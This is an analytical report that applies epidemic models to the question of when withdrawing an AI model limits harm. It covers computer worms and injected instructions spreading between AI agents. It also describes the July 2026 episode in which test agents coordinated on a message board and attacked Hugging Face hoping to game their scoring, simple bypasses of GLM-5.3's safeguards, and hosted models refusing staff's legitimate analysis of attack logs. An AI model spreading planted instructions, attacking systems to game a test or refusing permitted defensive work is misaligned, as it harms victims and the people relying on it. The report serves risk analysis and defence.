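Restarting a computer removed the worm but left the flaw, so the worm could infect it again. The worm was also programmed to resume on 1 August, and the news media widely covered its expected return. Even so, the share of previously infected machines with the repair rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day in late July. That share rose from 32 to 64 per cent only after the worm returned and infected about 275,000 machines. At 1.5 per cent a day, withdrawing an AI model for 18 days would give owners time to fix only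 about a quarter of the systems it was helping people to attack.

### How fast and how completely a network must react

*Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying to infect others ten times a second. It compared blacklisting, which blocks each infected machine after someone identifies it, with content filtering, which detects the worm itself and blocks every copy.

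If every network took part, blacklisting had to act within 20 minutes of each infection to keep the worm below 1 per cent of vulnerable machines after a day. Content filtering could be delayed by two hours. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so an infected machine making ten random attempts a second took about 20 minutes on average to find a vulnerable one. Blocking it sooner kept R, the average number of machines each infected machine went on to infect, below one. A delay in blacklisting recurs with every infection, like a delay in isolating patients, while a delay in filtering happens once, like a late lockdown.

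Faster worms leave much less time to respond. For a worm making 100 attempts a second, blacklisting had to begin within 3 minutes to limit infections to 10 per cent, and filtering within 18 minutes. At 1,000 attempts a second, even filtering had to begin within about 2 minutes.

These times assume that every network cooperates. Moore and colleagues also used a map of the real internet to test what happens when only some do. The table shows their results for Code Red when filtering begins after two hours.

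| Networks that filter | Routes between machines covered | Vulnerable machines infected after a day |
|---|---|---|
| 75% of customer networks | 75% | Over 25% |
| 20 largest internet providers | 95% | Under half |
| 40 largest internet providers | 98% | Under 5% |

Coverage has to be so high because a defence must block a share of 1 − 1/R of a worm's infection attempts to contain it. If a machine stays infected for a day and infects another every 20 minutes, R is about 72 and the defence has to block 98.6 per cent of attempts. A worm ten times as fast has an R of about 720 and a threshold of nearly 99.9 per cent. In the simulations, such a worm could infect 18 per cent of vulnerable machines even when the 100 largest providers filtered it within a second.

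Moore and colleagues blamed the 0.3 per cent of routes that those providers didn't cover. But that figure is the share of routes between networks. In their data, the providers didn't cover 1.1 per cent of routes between individual machines, which would leave the faster worm with an R of about 8 instead of 2.

### Networks with a few very busy members

Code Red chose its targets at random, so every vulnerable machine was equally exposed. Email viruses instead spread through people's contacts, and some people have far more contacts than others. *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2001) studies networks in which most members have few connections but a few have a very large number.

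In their model, infected machines recover at a rate of 1 and meanwhile infect each connected machine at a rate λ. If every machine has six connections, the infection dies out when λ is below about 1/6. In a very large scale-free network that also averages six connections, there is no such threshold. When λ is small, the share of machines that stay infected is roughly:

2 × e^(−1/(3λ))

With λ at 0.1, the infection would disappear from the even network, but about 7 per cent of machines in the uneven one would stay infected. With λ at 0.05, about 0.25 per cent of machines in the uneven network would stay infected. The infection persists there because the best-connected machines catch it easily and keep passing it back to neighbours that have recovered.

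This could explain a puzzle in records of 814 computer viruses from 1996 to 2000. Strains typically survived for 6 to 14 months while infecting only a tiny share of computers, even though anti-virus software was available within days or weeks. Slow installation of the software probably also accounts for some of that survival. Whether a threshold is absent depends on how the network is connected, and *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) describes work in which certain patterns of connection restore one.

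In *Immunization of complex networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found that protecting machines at random in such networks failed to prevent major outbreaks even at unrealistically high coverage, whereas protecting the best-connected machines first worked well. In one simulated network in their *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, protecting the best-connected 16 per cent or so of machines ended the infection. For AI agents, the equivalent of a well-connected machine may be a shared message board or document store that hundreds of them read.

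### Conficker's slow clean-up

The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, just after Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it used. A group of companies and researchers took over most of the internet addresses that the worm's creators used to send it commands. The creators largely lost control of the infected machines, but the worm stayed on them.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tracked those machines in 62 countries. Infections rose until about 2010, then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it could infect.

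Several countries had set up national centres to help people clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast infections declined. Only about half a dozen countries had these centres, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, and staff in Germany said much of the country's response had happened before its centre opened. Technological development and software piracy explained 78 per cent of the differences in peak infection between countries. People with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, so the researchers recommend delivering security fixes to them as well.

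Asghari and colleagues also tried standard epidemic models. The simplest one fitted the data reasonably well, but it assumes that a cleaned machine can't be reinfected, and some companies caught Conficker repeatedly. For some countries, different combinations of infection and recovery rates fitted equally well, so the researchers couldn't use the estimates to judge policies. They chose a purely descriptive curve instead, which fitted better in almost every country.

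Mozi, like Conficker, kept spreading after its creators stopped maintaining it. It had infected hundreds of thousands of internet-connected devices before an update in late 2023 that was meant to dismantle it. *MoZombie* (2026) found that devices were still spreading it more than two years later.

### Instructions that pass between AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, files or a web browser. Many agents keep notes from one task to the next. If harmful instructions get into those notes and the agent copies them into something another agent reads, the instructions can spread like a computer worm.

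*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated assistants that belonged to different people and never contacted each other, but whose users exchanged files. In the larger simulations, instructions planted in one file reached 60 to 80 per cent of the assistants, through chains of up to eight. The spread stopped wherever an assistant failed to remember the instructions or copy them into a new file. In the main experiments, an outside service run by the attacker helped keep the instructions intact, but strict limits on the assistants' internet access would block it. The users and their work were synthetic, and the researchers had refined the instructions for each model, so the experiment shows what a prepared attacker might achieve in a favourable setting.

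Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, found more obstacles to spread. They gave one of six coding agents a belief and told it to persuade the others, then checked whether the others recorded the belief as their own. Harmless beliefs, such as devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 resisted the idea that AI should dominate people, but Gemini 3 Flash and two other models adopted it. When the first agent could reach the rest only through an intermediary, few beliefs spread past the intermediary. A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune, though messages designed to defeat that warning might succeed more often. Papadopoulos and colleagues called the risk "real but currently limited".

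If each contact passes on the instructions with probability p, R is p multiplied by the number of contacts. *AgentWorm* (2026) measured values of p from 0.40 to 0.84, depending on the model, and assumed five contacts per round, which gives an R of 2.0 to 4.2. With two contacts per round, R would be 0.8 for the most resistant model, so the instructions would die out among agents using it. R would be 1.7 for the least resistant model, so they would still spread among its agents.

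*AgentWorm* also gives an R of 21 to 32, calculated over the whole time an agent stays infected. That time is about 20 rounds if monitoring catches 5 per cent of infected agents in each round. Like blacklisting, faster detection could therefore greatly reduce R even if the agents were just as easy to persuade.

Shared channels can also allow outbreaks among resistant models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) calculated that on a forum where every agent reads every post, even the most resistant model it considered would pass the outbreak threshold with more than ten agents. The calculation treats each agent's response as independent. Agents running the same model with the same instructions may all accept a message or all reject it, so an average R is a poor predictor of any single outbreak.

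Some published values of R can't show whether an outbreak is possible. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) tracked how mentions of capabilities spread among communities of AI agents. It warns that its formula gives an R above 1 whenever there is any adoption. It also counted mentions rather than agents that had gained or used a capability. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that R has to be estimated for each deployment, because R depends on the agents' contacts and safeguards as well as on the model.

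### Agents that start further agents

An agent can also divide a job among new agents. If each agent starts two more, there are 1,024 in the tenth generation. R is the average number of new agents each agent starts. A provider can limit R directly by refusing to start more agents.

Computing power usually limits this growth first. If an agent has to share a fixed computing budget with the agents it starts, the number of agents can rise while the total work stays the same. Growth continues only if the new agents can pay for or steal more computing power. The coding-agent experiment and the file-sharing simulation both used a fixed number of agents, so their results concern how instructions spread, not how agents multiply.

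### The attack on Hugging Face

Participation in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looked contagious. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analysed records from OpenAI and an independent review by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking skills. About 1,200 found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 684 joined the attack. For thirty hours only a small minority took part, and then most of the agents on the board joined within a day.

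Graber concluded that the agents were mostly reacting to the same public information, not infecting each other. Many believed that the test would check how they had obtained their answers, and they hoped to learn more about the scoring or get an acceptable solution by attacking. After a few agents found things that made attacking look more worthwhile, hundreds of others crossed their own thresholds for joining at about the same time. In Graber's basic model, extra attackers gave the remaining agents more reason to wait.

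The distinction affects which response would work. In a contagious outbreak, removing half the agents at random halves R and may end the outbreak. If the agents are all reacting to one message board, the remaining half are as likely to join as before, and closing the board is more effective. Direct influence may still have played a part. Among 30 runs the reviewers sampled at random, nine had received tasks that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The published data aren't detailed enough to show whether agents that received such tasks were more likely to attack.

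Graber recommends changing the agents' environment, including what a test rewards and what agents can see or reach, because developers can't be sure what every agent will want. At least some of these measures have to be in place before an attack begins. Only 28 of the 684 attackers stopped attacking before their runs ended, so removing their reason to attack partway through might have changed little. OpenAI could still have stopped them all by ending the runs.

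### Contaminated training data

AI models write text that people publish online, and developers then collect some of it to train new models. Repeated training on such text can make models less accurate and less varied, a problem known as model collapse. Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, treats collections of data and AI models as two populations that infect each other:

R = √[(β_D × β_M) / ((γ_D + μ_D) × (γ_M + μ_M))]

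D stands for data and M for models. Each β is a monthly infection rate, each γ is the rate at which people clean data or retrain models, and each μ is the rate at which data become obsolete or models are retired.

| Scenario | R |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | 1.10 |
| Baseline | 2.62 |
| Pessimistic | 6.63 |

These figures are scenario outputs. Wang says the calibration is illustrative and doesn't measure R for the real AI industry. Some of the inputs are very rough. The baseline cleaning rate, for example, comes from multiplying the accuracy of detection tools (about 85 per cent) by the share of platforms that use them (about 12 per cent). The model uses the result as a monthly rate, although neither number is a rate over time.

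Wang found that detecting and removing AI-written text had more influence on R than any other factor in the model. The baseline cleaning rate would still have to rise about eightfold to bring R below 1 without other changes. Companies could instead retrain or retire contaminated models sooner, but the average time a model stays contaminated would have to fall from a baseline of about 11 months to about seven weeks across the industry. Withdrawing one model would barely change R, and the text it had already produced would stay online.

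Wang also trained GPT-2, a small, old model, repeatedly on its own output. The variety of its text fell sharply, and a larger share of synthetic text did more damage. This supports the idea that contamination is harmful, but the experiment followed successive versions of one model, so it doesn't measure how quickly contamination spreads between companies.

### When withdrawing the model stops the spread

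Withdrawing a hosted model stops the spread if each new copy needs that model to run.

| What spreads | What makes new copies | Effect of withdrawing the hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| A worm that someone wrote with the model's help | Infected computers | None on existing copies |
| Instructions among agents that all use the model | The model | Stops while the model is off |
| Instructions among agents that use several models | Any model that accepts them | Stops only if R falls below 1 |
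| Agents that start further agents on the model | The model | Stops |
| Agents that run on downloaded weights | Computers beyond the provider's control | None |
| AI-written text in training data | Many companies' models | Very small |

When agents use several models, the effect of withdrawing one depends on the share of agents that use it. If all the models are equally susceptible and their agents mix at random, that share has to exceed the same threshold of 1 − 1/R for the spread to die out. The threshold is half the agents for an R of 2 and 76 per cent for an R of 4.2.

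But users are likely to move their agents to another model, so the substitute's resistance matters too. Moving every agent from the least resistant model in *AgentWorm* to the most resistant would stop the spread if agents had two contacts per round, because R would fall from 1.7 to 0.8. With five contacts, R would fall only from 4.2 to 2.0, and the instructions would keep spreading.

A provider may not need to withdraw the model, because it can instead add a warning to every agent's standing instructions, block a shared channel or limit how many agents can read it. These measures are less disruptive, and a provider that controls the agents' software can apply them within minutes. If they fail, the provider can use a switch like OpenAI's, which halts output within 35 seconds. That is fast enough for most of the worms that Moore and colleagues simulated, but the switch works only on computers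 that the provider controls.

The infection can also return when the provider restores the model. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* points out that instructions change an agent's behaviour through the text it reads, without changing the model's weights. Resetting an agent clears that text but leaves the agent as susceptible as before, just as restarting a computer during Code Red removed the worm but didn't prevent reinfection. Before restoring the model, the provider and its customers therefore have to clean the agents' stored notes and shared files, or make the agents resistant to the instructions in them.

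## Where the contagion analogy fails for software capabilities

Except for worms and self-copying instructions, most harmful use of AI models does not spread by contagion. People who want to do harm look for a tool that can help and use the best one they can get. Several epidemic findings depend on features of infection that this kind of harm lacks. Providers also have a kind of control over hosted models that no health ministry has over a virus.

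### Copies that never recover

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published the weights of the model WizardLM-2 and took them down about a day later, explaining that they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Other people had already downloaded the files, and some posted copies on Hugging Face, where anyone could get them. The model wasn't known to be dangerous, but Microsoft could have done little more if it had been.

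A lockdown works partly because infected people soon recover, but downloaded models have no equivalent of recovery, so the recovery rate (γ in the standard epidemic model) is zero. Blocking further downloads can at best hold the number of copies steady, however long the block lasts. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, likewise says that once a developer releases the weights, its options to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model are "lost permanently".

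Copies also become easier to use over time. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised AI chips (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). Few people own that much hardware, though they can rent it. But the research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year (*Open-weight models*).

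Roodman and Bye (2026) also estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from 30 cents a question to about four hundredths of a cent in just under 18 months. This was a 750-fold fall, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), drew on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the cost of hacking may fall at a different rate. At the same rate, an attack that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year.

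A downloaded copy of an old model usually becomes less dangerous only because its targets change, as software makers fix the flaws it could find and defenders get newer models. A government waiting for the copy to become harmless therefore depends on other people's repairs, whereas a health ministry can wait for infected people to recover.

### Demand where epidemics have fear

Fear slows an epidemic because people cut their contacts even without an order. But news that a model is unusually good at breaking into computers attracts people who want to do that. A government that publicly withdraws a model for this reason also advertises what the model can do. Governments therefore can't rely on growing alarm to limit misuse, although it may make software owners install fixes sooner.

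Use of AI is mostly beneficial, so a rising count of users doesn't measure harm the way a rising count of infections does. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. An analyst who inferred that harm had grown at the same rate would be assuming that new users are as likely to be malicious as earlier ones, and that each malicious user does as much damage as before.

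### Patches protect only the patched

Vaccination also protects unvaccinated people, because a disease dies out once enough people are immune. A patch offers no such indirect protection against an attacker who chooses targets one by one. If attackers can break into ten systems a day and half the owners install a patch, the attackers can still break into ten unpatched systems a day until none are left. Patching does protect other machines from worms, because a patched machine can't pass the worm on.

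Publishing a patch can put users who haven't installed it in more danger. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before the fix reaches users, and this interval is called the patch gap. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model identified what each fix was for and built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. If a victim simply visited a web page, the attacker could read files on their computer and steal saved passwords, according to the summary, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.

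A model withdrawal meant to give software makers time to fix flaws has to last until users have installed the fixes, not just until the makers publish them. Victims also don't become immune to further attacks, because an attacker can return through a different flaw.

### The same capability, reached separately

Every infection comes from an earlier one, so a place that keeps out every infected person stays free of the disease. But AI developers can reach the same capability without any contact with one another. On 23 June 2026, eleven days after Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI had upgraded its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that the new version outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. The security company Aisle also said its AI agents were beating Mythos in several tests.

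Z.ai had released the open-weight GLM-5.2 a week earlier, on 16 June. CAISI judged that it was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at the time, though still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. None of these companies needed Anthropic's weights.

Diseases that repeatedly pass from animals to people are a closer match for software capabilities than Covid-19 is. Isolating patients can end each outbreak, but new cases keep arriving from the animals. In the earlier equation, new infections equal R times the previous generation plus m arrivals. Withdrawing one model does not reduce m when the arrivals come from other AI laboratories.

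Rediscovery isn't always independent. Researchers change employers and read each other's papers, and some developers use distillation, which means training on the answers of a rival's model. A provider that prevents distillation may keep its lead longer, but it can't stop other companies from doing their own research.

### A switch that no virus has

Fully withdrawing a hosted model is faster, more complete and easier to reverse than any quarantine, so the epidemic evidence understates how well it works. People still cross closed borders and compliance with lockdowns fades, but Anthropic faced neither problem when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It could also have restored both models quickly if the alarm had proved false.

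However, the switch works only on what the provider controls, and some customers don't want the provider to have it. According to Commey, a US memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security requires government agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing systems used in their missions. An army has good reason to want this, but it means a provider may be unable to stop a dangerous model in some of the places where a failure would matter most.

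Central control of models can also prevent the victims of an attack from using them to respond. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face's staff tried to use leading hosted models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. The models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on their own computers, which they could do only because Z.ai had published the weights.

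### How far behind open-weight models are

Withdrawing a hosted model achieves little if an open-weight one can do the same job. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

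The gap is larger in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 of March (157) and GPT-5.5 of April (162). They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests. AISI had found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The two sets of results come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened again.

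| What the test measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General ability, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | Best available | 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated attacks on a network, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
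| Cyber index, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average. The lag grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and it fell another 29 days behind over the following month, although its capabilities had not declined.

The choice of test matters at least as much. On another index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so public scores may understate the lag of open-weight models.

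These averages may not hold for a particular dangerous skill. GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on the cyber index, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that it had beaten Fable 5, released only two months earlier, on a test of finding known security flaws. On 7 April, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models and found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights by the end of August, less than five months after Anthropic's announcement.

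Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. They reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. A substitute with weak safeguards can be more useful to an attacker than a stronger model that refuses to help.

### What a withdrawal buys

Withdrawing a model delays attackers only until they find a substitute. If a model causes harm at a constant rate of h a day, a withdrawal lasts W days and attackers need S days to find an equally good substitute, then:

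harm averted = h × (W or S, whichever is smaller)

If attackers use a model to cause 10 units of harm a day, or about 300 a month, withdrawing it permanently averts nothing when they can switch to a substitute immediately. It averts about 900 units if switching takes three months and about 2,100 if it takes seven. An 18-day withdrawal averts 180 units in either of the last two cases. If a substitute arrives after three months, keeping the model offline for a year still averts only about 900 units, and users who prefer the original lose it for nine more months.

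Rivals start catching up before a model is withdrawn. The published lags are measured from the closed model's release, so the time left before a substitute appears is the lag minus the model's age at withdrawal. The table shows the harm that a permanent withdrawal averts.

| Model's age at withdrawal | No lag | Three-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just released | 0 | 900 | 2,100 |
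| Two months | 0 | 300 | 1,500 |
| Five months | 0 | 0 | 600 |

Acting early is better here too, but for a different reason than in an epidemic. A week's delay adds 70 units while there is still no substitute, and nothing once there is one. It never causes the two- to fourfold increase estimated for the first wave of Covid-19.

In a rough comparison using Raschka's figures, Fable 5 scored lower than Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. An open-weight model had therefore overtaken Fable 5 by 4 November at the latest, 148 days after Fable 5's release. If Anthropic had never restored Fable 5, people who wanted a downloadable model of the same general ability would have waited five months at most. For the technique in Amazon's report, the time to substitute was zero, because weaker public models could reproduce its results.

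Attackers also differ in what they need. In a hypothetical case, half the harm comes from people who can switch to another hosted model at once, 30 per cent from people who need three months to find a substitute and 20 per cent from people who need seven. An 18-day withdrawal then averts only 90 of 180 units of harm, because half the harm continues from the first day. Using the average substitution time of 69 days would wrongly suggest that the withdrawal averts all 180. A permanent withdrawal averts 690 units.

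A substitute may also be less useful to attackers than the withdrawn model. If it allows seven units of harm a day instead of ten, the withdrawal averts three units a day until a better substitute arrives. This is a reason to compare what attackers can do with each model, not just the models' scores.

### Who has to wait

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey studies what happens when some people find substitutes sooner than others. The paper is about a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights, but withdrawing a hosted model raises the same problem, since it mainly affects people without alternatives. Commey distinguishes three groups: sophisticated attackers, such as foreign intelligence services; opportunistic attackers, who use whatever is easily available; and defenders, including the many small organisations that maintain software.

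Sophisticated attackers can steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Small defenders often can't do any of these, or may not be allowed to. In the model, members of each group obtain an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ per year, so the share still without one after t years is e^(−λt). Commey's illustrative values of λ are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. For opportunistic attackers, λ can be close to zero. The table shows what these values imply.

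| Group | Average wait | Have a substitute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 12.6 months | 61% |
| Defenders | 17.1 months | 50% |
| Opportunistic attackers | Very long | Almost none |

Restricting a model delays opportunistic attackers most, defenders less, and sophisticated attackers least. A restriction may therefore work well if a government mainly fears a wave of amateur criminals, but if it mainly fears a foreign intelligence service, the restriction may keep the capability from its own defenders for longer than from that service.

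Commey then compares four policies: permanent restriction, a head start for selected defenders before public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost no safeguards. With the illustrative values, the head start does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both do clearly better than permanent restriction. Across 2,048 combinations of values, immediate release with safeguards does best in 44 per cent, the head start in 31 per cent, permanent restriction in 18 per cent, and immediate release with almost no safeguards in 7 per cent.

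These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of values Commey allows. Permanent restriction does best in 8 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32 per cent when they are wide. Commey says the most important quantities, including how long real attackers need to find a substitute, remain unmeasured.

A head start helps only if defenders finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute. Commey gives the probability as:

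μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here λ is the sophisticated attackers' rate, τ is the length of the head start in years, and μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place. Commey sets μ at 2.5, which means defenders take 4.8 months on average. At that rate, a five-month head start succeeds about 55 per cent of the time. Even an unlimited head start succeeds only 72 per cent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute before defenders are protected.

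The model's most doubtful assumption is that each group finds its substitute independently. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, all three groups gained access on the same day, including the opportunistic attackers, who are almost permanently shut out in the model. A single open-weight release can therefore end a restriction's benefit against all three groups at once. The groups would then differ mainly in how quickly they could put the released AI system to use.

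### The dispute over speed

Some people who expect AI to change society very quickly compare the present with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The entrepreneur Matt Shumer made this comparison in *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that spread widely online in February 2026. He recalled February 2020, when a few people were worried about a virus abroad and almost everyone else carried on as normal.

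The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the opposite in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the much slower process of organisations changing their work to use them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign both the buildings and the work. They also note that about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and they would rather make society more resilient than try to stop capabilities from spreading.

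A virus starts with a few people and needs many doublings to reach millions. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of existing customers on its first day, so there may be no early period in which to withdraw it while few people have access. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms offers little reassurance, because a criminal can use a model without redesigning an institution. A critic of open-weight releases quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* said that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital can't do.

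The months after GLM-5.3's release are the best available test of how quickly harm follows a capability. The podcast host Rob Wiblin warned in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos Preview. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He wrote that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been more or less fine.

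A run of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view that such a release would speed up existing risks rather than create a wholly new level of danger, but he said he was nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive period of emergency repairs. He pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal who can exploit Firefox, for example, still has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

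Lambert's evidence is a better guide to the danger in August than in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If attackers had obtained an equally capable model in April, they could have used it before defenders had time to find those vulnerabilities. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release could therefore mean that the defenders' head start worked or that the danger was exaggerated, so a developer shouldn't treat a few weeks without visible attacks as proof of safety.

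### Product recalls and vulnerability disclosure

A product recall is often a better comparison than a quarantine when a model harms its own users by accident. One faulty phone doesn't make another faulty, so the harm depends on how many people use the product and for how long. Samsung recalled its Galaxy Note 7 in 2016 because the batteries could catch fire. By January 2017, customers had returned about 96 per cent of roughly three million phones, and Samsung had used software updates to stop many of the rest from charging. A provider can withdraw a hosted model without waiting for anyone to return it, so OpenAI could quickly replace the sycophantic GPT-4o with an earlier version for all its users.

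Product recalls are a poor guide to deliberate misuse, because owners of a dangerous phone usually want to get rid of it. They also can't copy it for free, unlike the people who reposted WizardLM-2.

For misuse, the disclosure of software flaws is a more useful analogy than contagion. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero team, for example, normally allows 90 days. Publishing too soon exposes users who don't have a fix, while waiting too long leaves them exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Economists have worked out how long the delay should be, and Commey notes that giving selected defenders early access to a model has the same structure.

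If others rediscover a flaw after an average of τ months, with the same chance each day, the probability that someone does so within T months is:

1 − e^(−T/τ)

With a τ of five months, close to the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, the probability is about 11 per cent over 18 days and 45 per cent over three months. These figures are only illustrative, because one case can't establish an average. But unlike the epidemic equations, the formula includes the possibility that someone else reaches the same point without any contact. A developer can compare the result with how long repairs take and decide whether a longer withdrawal is worthwhile.

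Disclosure is also an imperfect model for AI, because a patch that closes one flaw doesn't protect against a model that can keep finding new ones. People have to check, rank and repair a continuous flow of discoveries. In July 2026, the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to receive flaws found with AI and pass them to the people who can fix them. It had started accepting and ranking reports, but the announcement included no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. Anthropic has promised to take part. The effect of a future withdrawal may depend more on how quickly people make those repairs than on how quickly the company can switch off its model.
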